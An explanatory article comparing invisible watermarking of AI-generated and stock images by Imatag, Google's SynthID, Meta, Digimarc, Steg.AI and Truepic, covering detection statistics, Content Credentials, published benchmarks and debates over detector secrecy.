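# Imatag compared with SynthID, Meta, Digimarc, Steg.AI and Truepic in watermarking AI-generated images

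## What Imatag does and how invisible watermarks work

An invisible watermark is a signal in an image's pixels that people cannot see but software can detect. Picture agencies use these watermarks to track their photographs online, and since about 2023 developers of AI image generators have used them to label their systems' output. Imatag (often styled IMATAG), a company in Rennes, France, has focused on tracking photographs for most of its history and has more recently adapted its method to label AI-generated images.

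Researchers from INRIA, the French national research institute for digital science, founded Imatag in 2015, according to *ImageRights Joins the IMATAG Copyright Enforcement Partner Program* (2026), a press release on the website of CEPIC, the picture agencies' trade association. Chief executive Mathieu Desoubeaux started the company with three other computer scientists he had met at INRIA, according to CEPIC's *Mathieu Desoubeaux, Speaker of the Legal Webinar* (2020). He told the trade magazine Kaptur that before founding Imatag he had worked on video watermarking for a doctorate at the telecoms group Orange.

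### From photographers to picture agencies

A photograph's file usually carries metadata, text fields stored with the pixels that name the photographer, the agency and the licence. Websites and editing software often strip those fields. IMATAG's *SECURE AND MONITOR YOUR VISUAL CONTENT* (2018), a set of slides for an industry meeting, puts the share of web images without metadata at 97%. That is a vendor's estimate of its own market, but customers also complain about missing metadata. According to IMATAG (2022), the news agency AFP signed up partly because publishers often forget or erase its copyright information.

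Imatag's first product was a web service for individual photographers. Users uploaded pictures, then downloaded and published the marked copies, and Imatag's crawlers searched the web for the marks. At the end of 2017 the first gigabyte was free and 100 gigabytes cost €10 a month, according to PetaPixel's *Imatag Uses Invisible Watermarks to Protect Your Photos*. The online demo recognised quite small crops of a test picture but missed crops of the same size from a dark background with little detail.

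The photographer Andy Day tested Imatag's search service for the Fstoppers article *Auto-Detect Copyright Infringements*. He put marked photographs on his blog on January 23 and heard from Imatag six weeks later. His dashboard then showed 39 results, only one of them certified, from a crawl of about 107 million images. The service could not search Facebook or Instagram. Desoubeaux told Kaptur that marking a file took less than a second, but checking all the images people produce in a day would need hundreds of servers.

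Agencies and brands have since become the main customers. AFP marks every photo it distributes, and Imatag searches for those photos on the websites and in the newspapers of AFP's clients. Brands use the marks to trace leaks. The trade magazine GRC Outlook describes companies sending pictures of an unreleased product to suppliers, partners and market research panels. Such a company can give each recipient a differently marked copy and read the mark on any copy that leaks to find out who received it.

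On May 6, 2026, dpa Picture Alliance, the picture agency of the German news agency dpa, announced that it had chosen Imatag as its preferred invisible watermark. The agency distributes more than 300 million photos, videos, graphics and illustrations through over 350 partner agencies, according to CEPIC's *Germany’s leading picture agency adopts IMATAG to track image usage* (2026). That figure is the size of the catalogue, not the number of marked images. The agency wants to protect usage rights by linking each distributed image to its licensed origin, and to show that its pictures are authentic even after someone has stripped their metadata. It plans to deploy the watermark in phases.

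Two further agreements connect the marks to people who can collect money. On July 21, 2026, ImageRights International, a copyright enforcement firm in Boston, joined Imatag's partner programme. Imatag marks the images and finds copies online, and ImageRights's staff and partner law firms pursue the unlicensed uses, with no upfront cost to the rights holder. In May the Berlin firm PIXRAY had made a similar arrangement, which CEPIC's *Photo Agencies Can Now Pursue Infringements on Non-Exclusive Content* (2026) describes. PIXRAY's interest is in pictures that several agencies sell at once. Ordinary image search can find a suspicious copy of such a picture, but the agency cannot tell whether the publisher bought it from a competitor. If the copy carries a mark that only this agency embeds, the file came from this agency. (A publisher could in principle hold a competitor's licence and still have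 copied the marked file, so the mark does not quite settle the matter.)

Almost all of Imatag's traditional business concerns real photographs. AI labelling uses the same technique to mark synthetic images, and the European labelling duty in force since August 2026 has made that a market too. A mark on an AFP picture is evidence that the picture came from AFP, whereas a mark on a generator's output is evidence that software made the picture. A false match in the traditional business may therefore lead to a wrong invoice, while one in AI labelling labels a genuine photograph as fake. Edited photographs fall between these two cases. Pixel Magazine's *iOS 27.2 marca fotos editadas por IA com marca‑de‑água invisível* (2026) reported that, since iOS 27.2, Apple's Photos app has put an invisible mark of the same type as Google DeepMind's SynthID on real photos that a user retouches with its AI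 tools, as well as on wholly generated images.

### How a mark gets into an image and out again

Any invisible watermarking system has an embedder, which changes an image's pixels slightly, and a detector, which looks for that change. Both use a key, a secret value that determines which signal the embedder adds and the detector looks for.

A simplified scheme shows how software can find a change too small to see. It starts with a greyscale image of one million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The embedder uses the key to generate a random-looking list of one million +1s and −1s, then adds the list to the image, making each pixel one level brighter or darker. The detector generates the same list from the same key. It subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's entry in the list, and adds up the million products.

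In an unmarked image, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 levels around the average, the sum will usually be within about 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000 of zero. In a marked image, every pixel contributes an extra 1, which adds a million to the sum, twenty times the usual scatter. A detector with the wrong key generates a different list and gets a sum near zero.

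A mark can survive cropping for the same reason. If a tenth of the pixels remain, the signal falls to 100,000 and the scatter to about 16,000, so the signal is still more than six times the scatter. But the detector has to match the remaining pixels to the right part of the list, and resizing or rotating the image disturbs that alignment.

Older watermarking systems put the signal into selected frequencies of the image instead of single pixels, according to *WARP*, a comparison of 32 watermarking methods (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026). Most newer ones follow the design of a system named HiDDeN and train two neural networks together. The first network hides a message in an image. The image is then compressed, cropped or altered with noise, and the second network tries to recover the message. Training rewards marks that people cannot see and that survive the damage.

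Engineers measure visibility in decibels using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared change per pixel. A higher number means a less visible mark. The one-level change in the example gives 48.1 decibels, and a two-level change gives 42.1. In a technical post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, IMATAG (2024) described one of its marks as almost invisible at 46.8 decibels and a stronger version as slightly visible at 41.9. The company's commercial watermark averaged 45.0, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.4 levels out of 255.

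A watermark may also carry a payload, a message such as a customer number or an AI model's number. A 48-bit payload can distinguish about 281 trillion values. The methods that Abud and colleagues tested range from zero-bit watermarks, where the detector reports only whether the mark is present, to payloads of 1,024 bits. A longer payload has to fit in the same pixels, so at a given visibility each bit is usually less protected against damage. Tracing a leak requires a payload or a separate key for each recipient, but a zero-bit watermark is enough to label an image as synthetic.

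A watermark can be added after an image is made or while it is being generated. Post-hoc watermarking marks a finished image, and it is the only option for a news photograph, which has no generator to modify. In-generation watermarking changes the image generator so that its pictures come out already marked. Some methods alter the random noise the generator starts from, and others, such as Meta's Stable Signature, retrain part of the generator. IMATAG points out that retraining adds no extra work per image and that a user cannot switch the mark off by deleting a line of code. However, it gives less control over how visible the mark is, and the generator must be retrained for every new key.

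Robustness is how well a detector can find the mark after someone has changed the image. Imatag's press releases say that its mark survives cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots, but they give no error rates. They also don't distinguish routine changes, such as a website compressing every upload, from deliberate attempts to remove the mark, which are much harder to survive.

Forgery is the reverse problem, in which someone puts a valid-looking mark on an image that should not carry it. IMATAG warned that if a developer releases its embedder, anyone can mark a real photograph and pass it off as AI-generated. Releasing the full detector is also dangerous, because an attacker can read the expected signal from it and train a new embedder to produce that signal. Even a detector that returns only yes or no leaks information, because an attacker can submit many altered images and learn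 from the results. The company concluded that developers should control and limit access to detectors, which is hard to reconcile with any scheme in which the public is supposed to check images for itself.

### Content Credentials and why they come with a watermark

Content Credentials are signed records of an image's origin that follow a standard written by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, notes that people often use the two names interchangeably, although C2PA is the organisation. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a manifest, which can state what made the image and how it was later edited, and cryptographically signs it together with a digital fingerprint of the file. C2PA (2025) explains that the signature relies on the same kind of certificate that secures websites. A recognised authority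 vouches for the signer, and software can check the chain of certificates back to that authority. If someone later alters the image or the manifest, verification fails.

A valid credential can hold a detailed history, and it is very hard to forge without the signer's private key. It proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer told the truth. The record is normally stored in the file's metadata, so a platform that strips metadata removes the whole history.

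A watermark, by contrast, holds very little information but stays in the pixels. When the two are combined, the watermark carries an identifier that points to a stored copy of the manifest, so software can recover the credentials after the file has lost them. Digimarc, an American watermarking company, led the C2PA working group on this with Adobe, and version 2.1 of the standard includes a common method for doing it.

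AFP tried the combination with Imatag during the 2024 US elections. A prototype Nikon camera signed each picture as it was taken, and AFP stored the original on a secure server. Before distributing the edited copy, AFP embedded an Imatag watermark that linked it to the original. Anyone could read the mark and see the original with WeVerify, a browser plugin that many fact-checkers use, according to AFP (2025). The agency called the test a success but did not report how many photographs it covered or how often a check failed. An open plugin also gives an attacker some of the access that Imatag had advised against earlier in the same year, though an operator can reduce the danger by limiting the number of queries.

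### How a detector decides

A detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. The threshold determines the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector reports as marked.

Suppose that a detector extracts 48 bits from an image and counts how many match the 48 bits of a given key. An unmarked image, in the ideal case, yields random bits, so each one matches with probability one half and the average score is 24. The probability of m or more matches is

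P(M ≥ m) = [C(48, m) + C(48, m+1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸,

where C(48, m) is the number of ways to choose m bits out of 48. For m = 41 the numerator is 87,825,941 and the denominator about 281 trillion, which gives roughly 3.1 in 10 million. A threshold of 41 therefore allows for seven damaged bits while keeping false alarms rare.

Lowering the threshold lets the detector find more damaged marks but also raises more false alarms. At 35 matches, the chance of flagging an unmarked image is about 1 in 1,000. On a billion unmarked images, that means about a million wrong flags, compared with about 310 at a threshold of 41. If the same platform also received a million marked images and the detector caught every one, about half of all its flags would be wrong. Meta used similar arithmetic to argue for watermarks over software that guesses from an image's appearance. Meta said the best such software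 had a false positive rate of about 1 in 100, or 10 million wrong flags on a billion images, and caught only about half of the edited AI images.

The chance of a false match grows with the number of keys tested. If an agency gives each of 1,000 customers a separate key and checks a found image against all of them, the chance rises from 3.1 in 10 million to about 3 in 10,000.

All these figures assume that unmarked images produce evenly random bits, which may not be true in practice. IMATAG found that it wasn't true for the watermark included in the original code of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, so the formula gives only a rough indication of that watermark's error rate. A developer can correct for the bias or measure the false positive rate directly on unmarked images, but confirming a rate of 3 in 10 million by direct measurement takes tens of millions of images.

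Meta's researchers released the code along with their paper, *The Stable Signature*. Imatag has published a demonstration detector and four versions of a marked component for an image generator on Hugging Face, but it keeps its commercial watermark private. Steg.AI is an American watermarking company, and Truepic works mainly with signed credentials.

| Organisation | What it marks | Who can run the detector | Is the method public? |
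|---|---|---|---|
| Imatag | Mostly customers' real photographs and video; also AI images | Imatag and its customers; the public in AFP's test and for the demonstration mark | Demonstration version yes, commercial version no |
| Google DeepMind (SynthID) | Output of Google's AI models | Anyone can check an image through Google's Gemini app; Google keeps the software | In outline, without the image detector's code |
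| Meta | Its own AI images; research methods that others can use | Anyone, for the research code | Yes, for the research methods |
| Digimarc | Customers' images, video and audio | Customers, and others through Digimarc's software | Patents yes, commercial software no |
| Steg.AI | Customers' images and video | Customers, through Steg.AI's service | Commercial version no |
| Truepic | Photographs and AI images, with signed credentials | Anyone with software that reads Content Credentials | C2PA standard yes, Truepic's own software no |

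## Google and Meta: AI developers that mark their own images

A company that runs an image generator knows that its pictures are synthetic and can mark each one before the user sees it. Without a mark, anyone who comes across the picture later has to guess from its appearance. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect such guesses to get harder as generators improve, and point out that even a correct guess would not identify the generator. Their paper, *SynthID-Image*, describes the watermark that Google announced in August 2023 and now puts on all its AI-generated imagery. They argue that a watermark helps against misinformation only if a company puts the same one, or as few different ones as possible, on everything it generates.

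### How SynthID works

Google chose post-hoc watermarking, although it owns its generators and could have built the mark into them. In-generation watermarking ties the mark to one generator's design, so every new model would need another mark and possibly another detector. A single post-hoc embedder serves all the models, and the payload can record which one made the image. Google's engineers can also update the embedder or switch it off without changing a generator. Post-hoc watermarking slightly alters every image and adds a short delay, which the engineers try to keep under 10% of the generation time.

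The detector's speed matters more than the embedder's, because Google expects platforms and search engines to run detectors on most of what people share online, far more often than anyone runs the embedder. Some in-generation methods detect their watermark by running the generator backwards, which takes a lot of computation at that scale.

SynthID's embedder and detector are neural networks that Google trains together, as in HiDDeN. Call the embedder f and the detector g, which answers +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one. Let x be an image and τ a random alteration such as a crop. Training looks for the f and g that minimise the average of

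ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, d measures how different two images look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. A larger ε allows a tougher but more visible mark. Google treats finding the mark and reading the payload as separate problems, so the detector can report a mark even when it cannot recover the whole message.

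Google relied more on people than on PSNR to judge whether the mark was visible. Team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick the marked one. Google aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Logos, smooth gradients and black-and-white pictures were the hardest to mark invisibly. Google can leave nearly uniform images unmarked, so a missing mark on a very plain picture is weak evidence that no AI made it.

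Gowal and colleagues set the detector's threshold by comparing each new image with a stored set of unmarked ones, rather than by coin-flip arithmetic. If k of n stored images score at least as high as the new image, its p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1). For example, if none of 9,999 stored images scores as high, the p-value is 1 in 10,000. Flagging only images with a p-value of at most 1 in 1,000 keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, as long as the stored images resemble the ones people submit. The detector can also return no verdict in doubtful cases.

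The difficulty of removing or forging a mark depends mostly on what the attacker has. An attacker with a copy of the detector's network can calculate which tiny pixel changes will cause a wrong result. One who can only submit images can train a substitute detector and hope that changes that work on the substitute also work on the original. Having the same image with and without the mark makes removal or forgery much easier, particularly against a post-hoc system.

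Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible. They aim to make attacks impractical at scale for outsiders who can only submit queries, and do not claim that the watermark withstands someone who has the network. Google therefore keeps the detector on its own servers, where it can limit the number of queries. It also trains the embedder to fit each mark to the content of its image, so that a mark copied from one picture is less likely to work on another. To further guard against forgery, the company could store a compact description of every image it generates and accept a mark only if the image also matches a stored description. This requires storage, and chance matches become more common as the database grows.

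Google can replace a detector at any time, but it cannot re-mark images already in circulation, so any weakness in an embedder remains in every image it has marked.

### The SynthID-O benchmark

The paper's test results are for SynthID-O, a version Google offers to partners, not the one it uses on its own images. SynthID-O puts a 136-bit payload into a 512-by-512-pixel image. The researchers marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and altered them in 30 ways, including rotation, compression, added noise and photo filters. They set each method's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strongest version of every alteration, and kept that threshold throughout. Many earlier papers had reset the threshold for each alteration, which makes the results look better.

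SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked images after alterations of random strength, and the next best method detected 90.62%. The table gives detection rates at the strongest settings. Ties in some methods' scores allow a narrow range of results, so the table shows the midpoint for those methods.

| Method | Developer | Payload (bits) | All alterations, strongest setting | Several alterations combined, strongest setting |
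|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | Google | 136 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Watermark Anything | Meta | 32 | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | Meta | 256 | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| TrustMark-Q | Adobe | 100 | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| StegaStamp | University of California, Berkeley | 100 | 66.7% | 27.5% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | Meta | 96 | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| InvisMark | Microsoft | 100 | 60.3% | 7.4% |
| TrustMark-P | Adobe | 100 | 54.4% | 4.5% |

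Reading the payload was harder than detecting the mark. SynthID-O recovered 89.46% of the bits under the strongest combined alterations, leaving about 14 of the 136 wrong. Some of the bits must therefore be used for error correction to make an identifier usable.

To measure visibility, the researchers collected 10,000 ratings per method on 1,000 generated images. Raters saw either the marked or the unmarked version of an image and looked for flaws. SynthID-O added the fewest flaws and StegaStamp the most. TrustMark-Q and the first Video Seal scored well on automatic measures such as PSNR but poorly with the human raters, which is a reason for caution about any supplier that reports only PSNR.

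Google's lead is large, but Google chose the 30 alterations and trains its watermark to survive a wide range of common image changes. It ran the rivals with their default settings, and Meta designed Video Seal mainly for video. The alterations are changes that ordinary users and apps make to pictures, and none is a deliberate attack.

The paper compares SynthID only with research models that anyone can download, so the results do not show how it performs against the commercial products of Imatag, Digimarc or Steg.AI. The comparison also leaves out Stable Signature. The paper mentions Imatag only in its survey of related work, as a commercial service that seems to focus on tracking content and identifying leaks.

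### From Google's own mark to a shared one

Google first marked its own output and then recruited other companies. Its May 2025 post *SynthID Detector* reports that Nvidia agreed early that year to mark videos from its Cosmos model. The post also offered journalists and researchers a waiting list for a site that checks for the watermark. Google later added checking to the Gemini app, where a user uploads an image and asks whether Google AI made it. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the reply combines the watermark check with the model's own reasoning.

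In May 2026 Google extended SynthID checks to Search and Chrome. It also let partners including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva try an API for running the checks from their own software, according to InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026). At that point Google had decided against a public checking site, ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search* reported. In early October it opened one to everybody. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by then Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, up from 100 billion in May, and was handling over a million checks a day.

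OpenAI's decision to join was the most striking, because it competes with Google and had earlier announced its own invisible image watermark. It has put SynthID on images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API since May 2026, and on audio since July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for the Content Credentials it has attached to its images since 2024. OpenAI also runs its own checking page. The result is inconclusive if the page finds neither signal, because someone may have removed them.

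The invisible mark Apple introduced with iOS 27.2 in November is SynthID. According to Apple's documentation, cited in Ubergizmo's *Your iPhone Photos Get Invisible AI Watermarks; How To Check* (2026), the system adds the mark when someone uses tools such as Clean Up, Expand or Image Playground. Ubergizmo enlarged a photo with Expand and uploaded it to Google's site, which detected the mark. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also lists the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners.

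The public site checks only for SynthID, so it doesn't flag AI images from companies outside the scheme. A positive result is also ambiguous. Google's sample wording, "was made or edited with Google AI", covers both an invented scene and a holiday photo from which someone has removed a stranger. As more phones mark retouched photos, more of the positive results will be for pictures of real events.

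Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the site's terms require users to sign in, set daily limits and forbid automated bulk checking. Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. It acknowledges false alarms "in very rare cases" but gives no rate. The benchmark's 0.1% false-alarm rate would be too high for a service of this size, because a million checks a day on unmarked files would produce about 1,000 wrong results. Google presumably uses a stricter threshold, but outsiders can't confirm that.

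### Microsoft's identifiers and the privacy objection

Microsoft marks images from its Paint and Photos apps with its own invisible watermark. The security researcher Xusheng Li took the software apart and described the scheme in August 2026 in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*. Some PCs generate the image locally, but the app first sends the user's prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the approved prompt with a 128-bit identifier. The PC then generates the image, and the app writes the identifier into the pixels between a fixed opening byte and a checksum. The app repeats each of the resulting 144 bits at least three times. If this step fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the image. Paint also has an optional visible watermark, but turning it off does not affect the invisible one.

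An image can be labeled "made by AI" without an identifier. A separate identifier for each image, issued in reply to a particular prompt, would let Microsoft connect a picture found online to that prompt, and perhaps to an account, if it keeps records of them. Li's analysis shows that the identifier exists and where it comes from, but cannot show what Microsoft stores on its servers.

The essay *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026) makes the same complaint about SynthID, noting that 136 bits have room for a 64-bit database entry and 72 bits of error correction. That capacity is not evidence that Google marks images with its users' identities. Gowal and colleagues say that the payload lets Google serve different "generative models, users and deployment scenarios", which is too vague to settle the matter. A company could answer the objection without revealing its key by publishing what its payload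 contains.

### Meta's Stable Signature and its successors

Researchers at Meta and Inria, the French institute that Imatag's founders came from, published Stable Signature in 2023. It watermarks images as latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate them. These models first create a compressed version of the image, and Stable Signature changes only the decoder, the component that turns this version into pixels.

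The first stage produces an extractor, a network that reads 48 bits from an image. The researchers train it together with an embedder, as in HiDDeN, and then discard the embedder. They also correct the extractor's output for the bias in the bits it reads from ordinary images.

In the second stage the developer picks a fixed 48-bit signature, m, and retrains the decoder to produce it. Ordinary images go through the generator's own compression step to give a compressed version z. The original decoder D and the new decoder Dₘ each rebuild the picture from z, and the extractor W reads the bits in the new decoder's version. Training adjusts Dₘ to reduce

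(mismatch between W(Dₘ(z)) and m) + λ × (visible difference between Dₘ(z) and D(z)),

where λ sets how much weight appearance gets. The extractor stays fixed. About a hundred training steps are enough, which takes roughly a minute on one graphics processor. From then on every picture carries the signature, whatever the prompt. To check an image, the developer runs the extractor and counts the matching bits. In the paper's own tests this identified more than 90% of images that had lost nine tenths of their area to cropping, with a false positive rate below one in a million.

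Because retraining takes so little compute, a developer can give every customer a decoder with a different signature and later tell whose copy made an image. Imatag's marked components for image generators adapt this method. Gowal and colleagues object that the mark remains tied to the details of one generator, and that Stable Signature's tests left out several common kinds of noise.

Most of Meta's later public releases have been post-hoc, like SynthID. Watermark Anything carries only 32 bits but can mark part of an image and identify which part is marked. Video Seal, released in December 2024, works on video and still images. Version 1.0 increased its payload from 96 to 256 bits. In 2025, Meta's researchers released Chunky Seal, which carries 1,024 bits, and Pixel Seal, which is designed to make the mark less visible. Meta also maintains a public benchmark, Omni Seal Bench.

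Outsiders know much less about the watermarking Meta uses in its own products. Meta has a tool for checking pictures from its Muse Image models, but Constantin writes that Reuters found in July 2026 that it missed cropped copies of Meta's own AI-generated images. Cropping is among the most common edits people make. It would be wrong to blame Video Seal for that failure, or to credit Muse Image with Video Seal's test results, without knowing whether Muse Image uses Video Seal.

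### Published or secret

Meta publishes its research methods, while Google shares SynthID's image embedder and detector only with its partners. Google's paper is a good argument for publication. Its researchers could download models from Meta, Adobe and Microsoft and report their weaknesses in precise detail, whereas those companies would need a partnership to do the same with SynthID-O. Publication also lets a small developer mark its images without a contract, and lets a journalist check a confidential picture without uploading it.

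Google replies that once the detector's network is public, removing the mark becomes "particularly easy" for attackers, in Gowal and colleagues' words. A public embedder also gives attackers unlimited pairs of marked and unmarked images. Imatag takes the same view.

Supporters of openness can answer that cryptographers routinely publish their methods and hide only the keys. A developer could likewise use Meta's published training code to train its own extractor and keep that private. In a neural watermark, the trained network largely serves as the key, so a developer who uses Meta's downloaded network unchanged shares that key with everyone else who has it. But even a privately trained network may resemble the public ones closely enough for an attack on one to work on another, a risk that Gowal and colleagues raise about releasing models from the same family.

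Secrecy also weakens as people use the system. Anyone with an account can now query Google's detector, within the daily limit. Someone who retouches their own photo on an iPhone has both the original and a marked version, which is close to the pairs the paper warns about. The ban on bulk checks slows attackers, but it also stops independent testers from measuring the false positive rate, which takes many thousands of images. Larger quotas for vetted testers would ease that conflict without releasing the detector.

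When a company releases an image generator for download instead of running it on its own servers, users can replace the decoder and avoid the watermark. Stable Diffusion's original decoder is public and reads the same compressed images as a version retrained with Stable Signature, so a user can swap one for the other and get unmarked pictures. A post-hoc mark, which is added after the image is generated, is even easier to avoid because the user only has to skip that step. Keeping the watermark's key secret does not help in either case, because the user never has to find or break the mark.

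A developer can make it harder to swap in an unmarked decoder by never releasing one. The user then has to retrain the marked decoder without access to the extractor. The Stable Signature paper tested this attack and reported that visible flaws appeared before the signature was gone, though independent researchers later disputed how much protection that gives. Marking open models is still useful for labelling everyday pictures, because most people use the files as they come and the mark will still be on most of their images. It is much less useful against someone who sets out to deceive.

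Gowal and colleagues suggest future work on a watermark based on digital signatures, which might resolve the dispute. A private key would create the mark and a public key would check it, so anyone could run the detector without being able to forge the mark. Removal would still be a problem, because an attacker with a public detector could keep altering an image until the detector no longer found the mark.

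## Imatag, Digimarc, Steg.AI and Truepic: watermarks and credentials from outside suppliers

SynthID suits a company that runs its own image generators. A picture agency's catalogue is mostly photographs, and any synthetic pictures in it may come from many generators, not all of which add a developer's watermark. An outside supplier can mark all these images the same way, because a post-hoc embedder needs only the finished pixels.

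A supplier can also give each customer a private key, so that one agency's detector doesn't detect the marks on another agency's pictures. A company that marks both photographs and synthetic images can use a different key for each kind. It would need separate keys with a zero-bit watermark, which carries no message and so can't distinguish the two kinds by itself. A news agency can't have the mark that authenticates its photographs also appear on synthetic images.

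Independence from AI developers matters most to organisations that handle pictures from all of them. A newspaper may not want to upload a confidential image to Google, and a company that adopts SynthID depends on Google to keep the detector available on acceptable terms. According to *Resemble AI vs iMatag* (Ahmed, 2026), Imatag will install its software on a customer's own servers, and its monitoring plans start at about €299 a month. Ahmed runs Resemble AI, a competitor, and the comparison is a sales page with no test results. He lists images and video as Imatag's main media in one place and credits the company with audio watermarking in another. He also writes that Imatag usually traces leaks to a file and not to a user, which is hard to reconcile with the practice of giving each recipient a differently marked copy.

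European law has brought suppliers new potential customers. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the EU's code of practice asks AI providers to put an imperceptible watermark on all their output, generally alongside a second machine-readable mark. Following the code is voluntary, but the underlying duty to label is mandatory, with a maximum penalty of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land. In a study for the European Commission, the computer scientist Mario Fritz points out that small developers may have no watermarking specialists and suggests that large cloud companies could sell them watermarking as a service (Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*). Those companies would then compete with the independent suppliers. Google is already moving towards this with partners such as Shutterstock, which, as a picture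 library, is the kind of customer Imatag usually sells to.

An independent mark is also less useful for labelling than for tracing leaks. A company tracing leaks needs only its own detector, but an AI label helps the public only if other people's software can read it. Google's checking site, for example, will not find an Imatag watermark. Fritz notes that platforms could run a separate detector for every scheme, but that this could quickly become impractical.

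Fritz is also sceptical of the suppliers' technology. When participants in his consultation pointed out that a watermarking industry had existed for over 25 years, he replied that its products, as far as anyone currently understood, were not robust enough for AI labelling. He added that the larger comparative studies had left them out, so nobody could say exactly how useful they were. But without such studies, there is little basis for calling the products too weak. Imatag has at least published its own test.

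### Imatag's demonstration on SDXL Turbo

Stability AI released SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, on November 28, 2023. Two days later, Imatag put a demonstration on Hugging Face that watermarked images as the model generated them. Imatag explained the method in January 2024. A developer could add the watermark to an image-generation program with five lines of code.

The demonstration combined Stable Signature, which retrains a generator's decoder, with Imatag's own detector, BZH (Blind Zero-bit Hiding). BZH turns the image into a vector v′, a long list of numbers, and compares it with a vector v set by the key, instead of reading bits. Both vectors have length 1, so their correlation c = v · v′ is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

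The detector then works out a p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would reach a correlation above c by chance. If unmarked images produce vectors that point in every direction equally often, then for c ≥ 0

P(C > c) = ½ × I(1 − c²; (d − 1)/2, ½),

where d is the number of entries in the vector and I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistics software can calculate. The result is the share of a sphere's surface that lies within a certain angle of the key's vector.

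IMATAG's post leaves out the ½. At c = 0 its version gives a probability of 1, but the correct value is 0.5 because half of all random vectors have a negative correlation with the key. The printed formula would double every p-value. This makes the test more conservative and hardly matters at the thresholds IMATAG had in mind, which went down to 1 in a trillion.

Long vectors make chance matches rare. A random vector with three entries has a 35% chance of a correlation above 0.3, while one with 256 entries has a chance of about 1 in 2 million. A mark can therefore lose most of its strength to editing and still be detectable.

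The formula fails if unmarked images tend to produce vectors that point in similar directions. A key pointing the same way would then cause false alarms. Drawing a new random key for every test would average this out, but the demonstration used a single fixed key. Imatag therefore applied a correction called whitening. It ran the detector on Flickr100k, a collection of photographs, and learned a transformation that centres the vectors on zero and makes them vary equally in all directions.

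To test the correction, Imatag calculated p-values for 5,000 unmarked AI-generated images. Valid p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 1% of images below 0.01 and 10% below 0.1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far the p-values depart from that even spread. Before whitening, the probability of a departure as large as the one Imatag found occurring by chance was 4 × 10⁻³⁴, so the original p-values were clearly wrong. After whitening, the probability was 0.26, so chance could easily explain the remaining departure.

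This supports the formula for common p-values but is little evidence for its accuracy at very small ones. Among 5,000 unmarked images, about five should have p-values below 1 in 1,000, and none should come near 1 in a trillion. The claim of almost no false alarms at the strictest threshold therefore depends on the formula staying accurate at p-values far smaller than those Imatag checked.

Imatag also changed how the decoder learns. Stable Signature penalises each wrong bit, but BZH has no bits, so Imatag used the loss Lₘ = −v · v′, which falls as the extracted vector turns towards the key's. The full training objective was

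L = Lᵢ + λLₘ,

where Lᵢ measures image quality and λ sets the weight given to the watermark.

Meta and Inria's researchers had trained the marked decoder to imitate the original one. Imatag dropped that requirement, reasoning that a developer who wants the mark to last should never release an unmarked decoder, so the outputs need not match. It returned to the loss first used to train Stable Diffusion's decoder, which rewards a plausible reconstruction of the input picture. That loss relies on a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from originals. As far as Imatag knew, nobody had released the one used for Stable Diffusion, so it trained a new one. By varying λ, it produced four decoders, named weak, medium, strong and extreme.

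The detector rescales every image to fit a 256-pixel side before reading it. Shrinking an image therefore interferes little with detection, but a developer who changes the generator's output size has to retrain the decoder.

### Imatag's benchmark

Imatag generated about 5,000 images with SDXL Turbo, using captions from the COCO research dataset as prompts. It compared the four decoders with five post-hoc watermarks. Lamark, Imatag's commercial watermark, had an average PSNR of 45.0 decibels. Three BZH marks of increasing strength had 46.8 (BZH1), 43.8 (BZH2) and 41.9 (BZH3). DCTDWT, the older watermark from Stable Diffusion's original code, had 42.6.

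On unaltered images, lamark's detector made no mistakes. DCTDWT and the weak decoder did worst. The extreme decoder, whose mark was plainly visible, only matched BZH1, the faintest of the three BZH marks. So before any editing, marking finished images worked much better than building the mark into the generator.

Imatag next brightened each picture by a factor of 1.5, cropped it to the central 50% and saved it as a JPEG at 80% quality. Lamark performed best by a wide margin. BZH1 dropped to the level of the weak decoder, and DCTDWT did worse than random guessing.

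The severe test used the same brightening and a 50% crop, but also halved the picture's dimensions and cut the JPEG quality to 50%. Lamark lost its lead and tied with BZH2. Only BZH3 still performed reasonably well, but it is quite visible, with about twice lamark's average squared change to the pixels.

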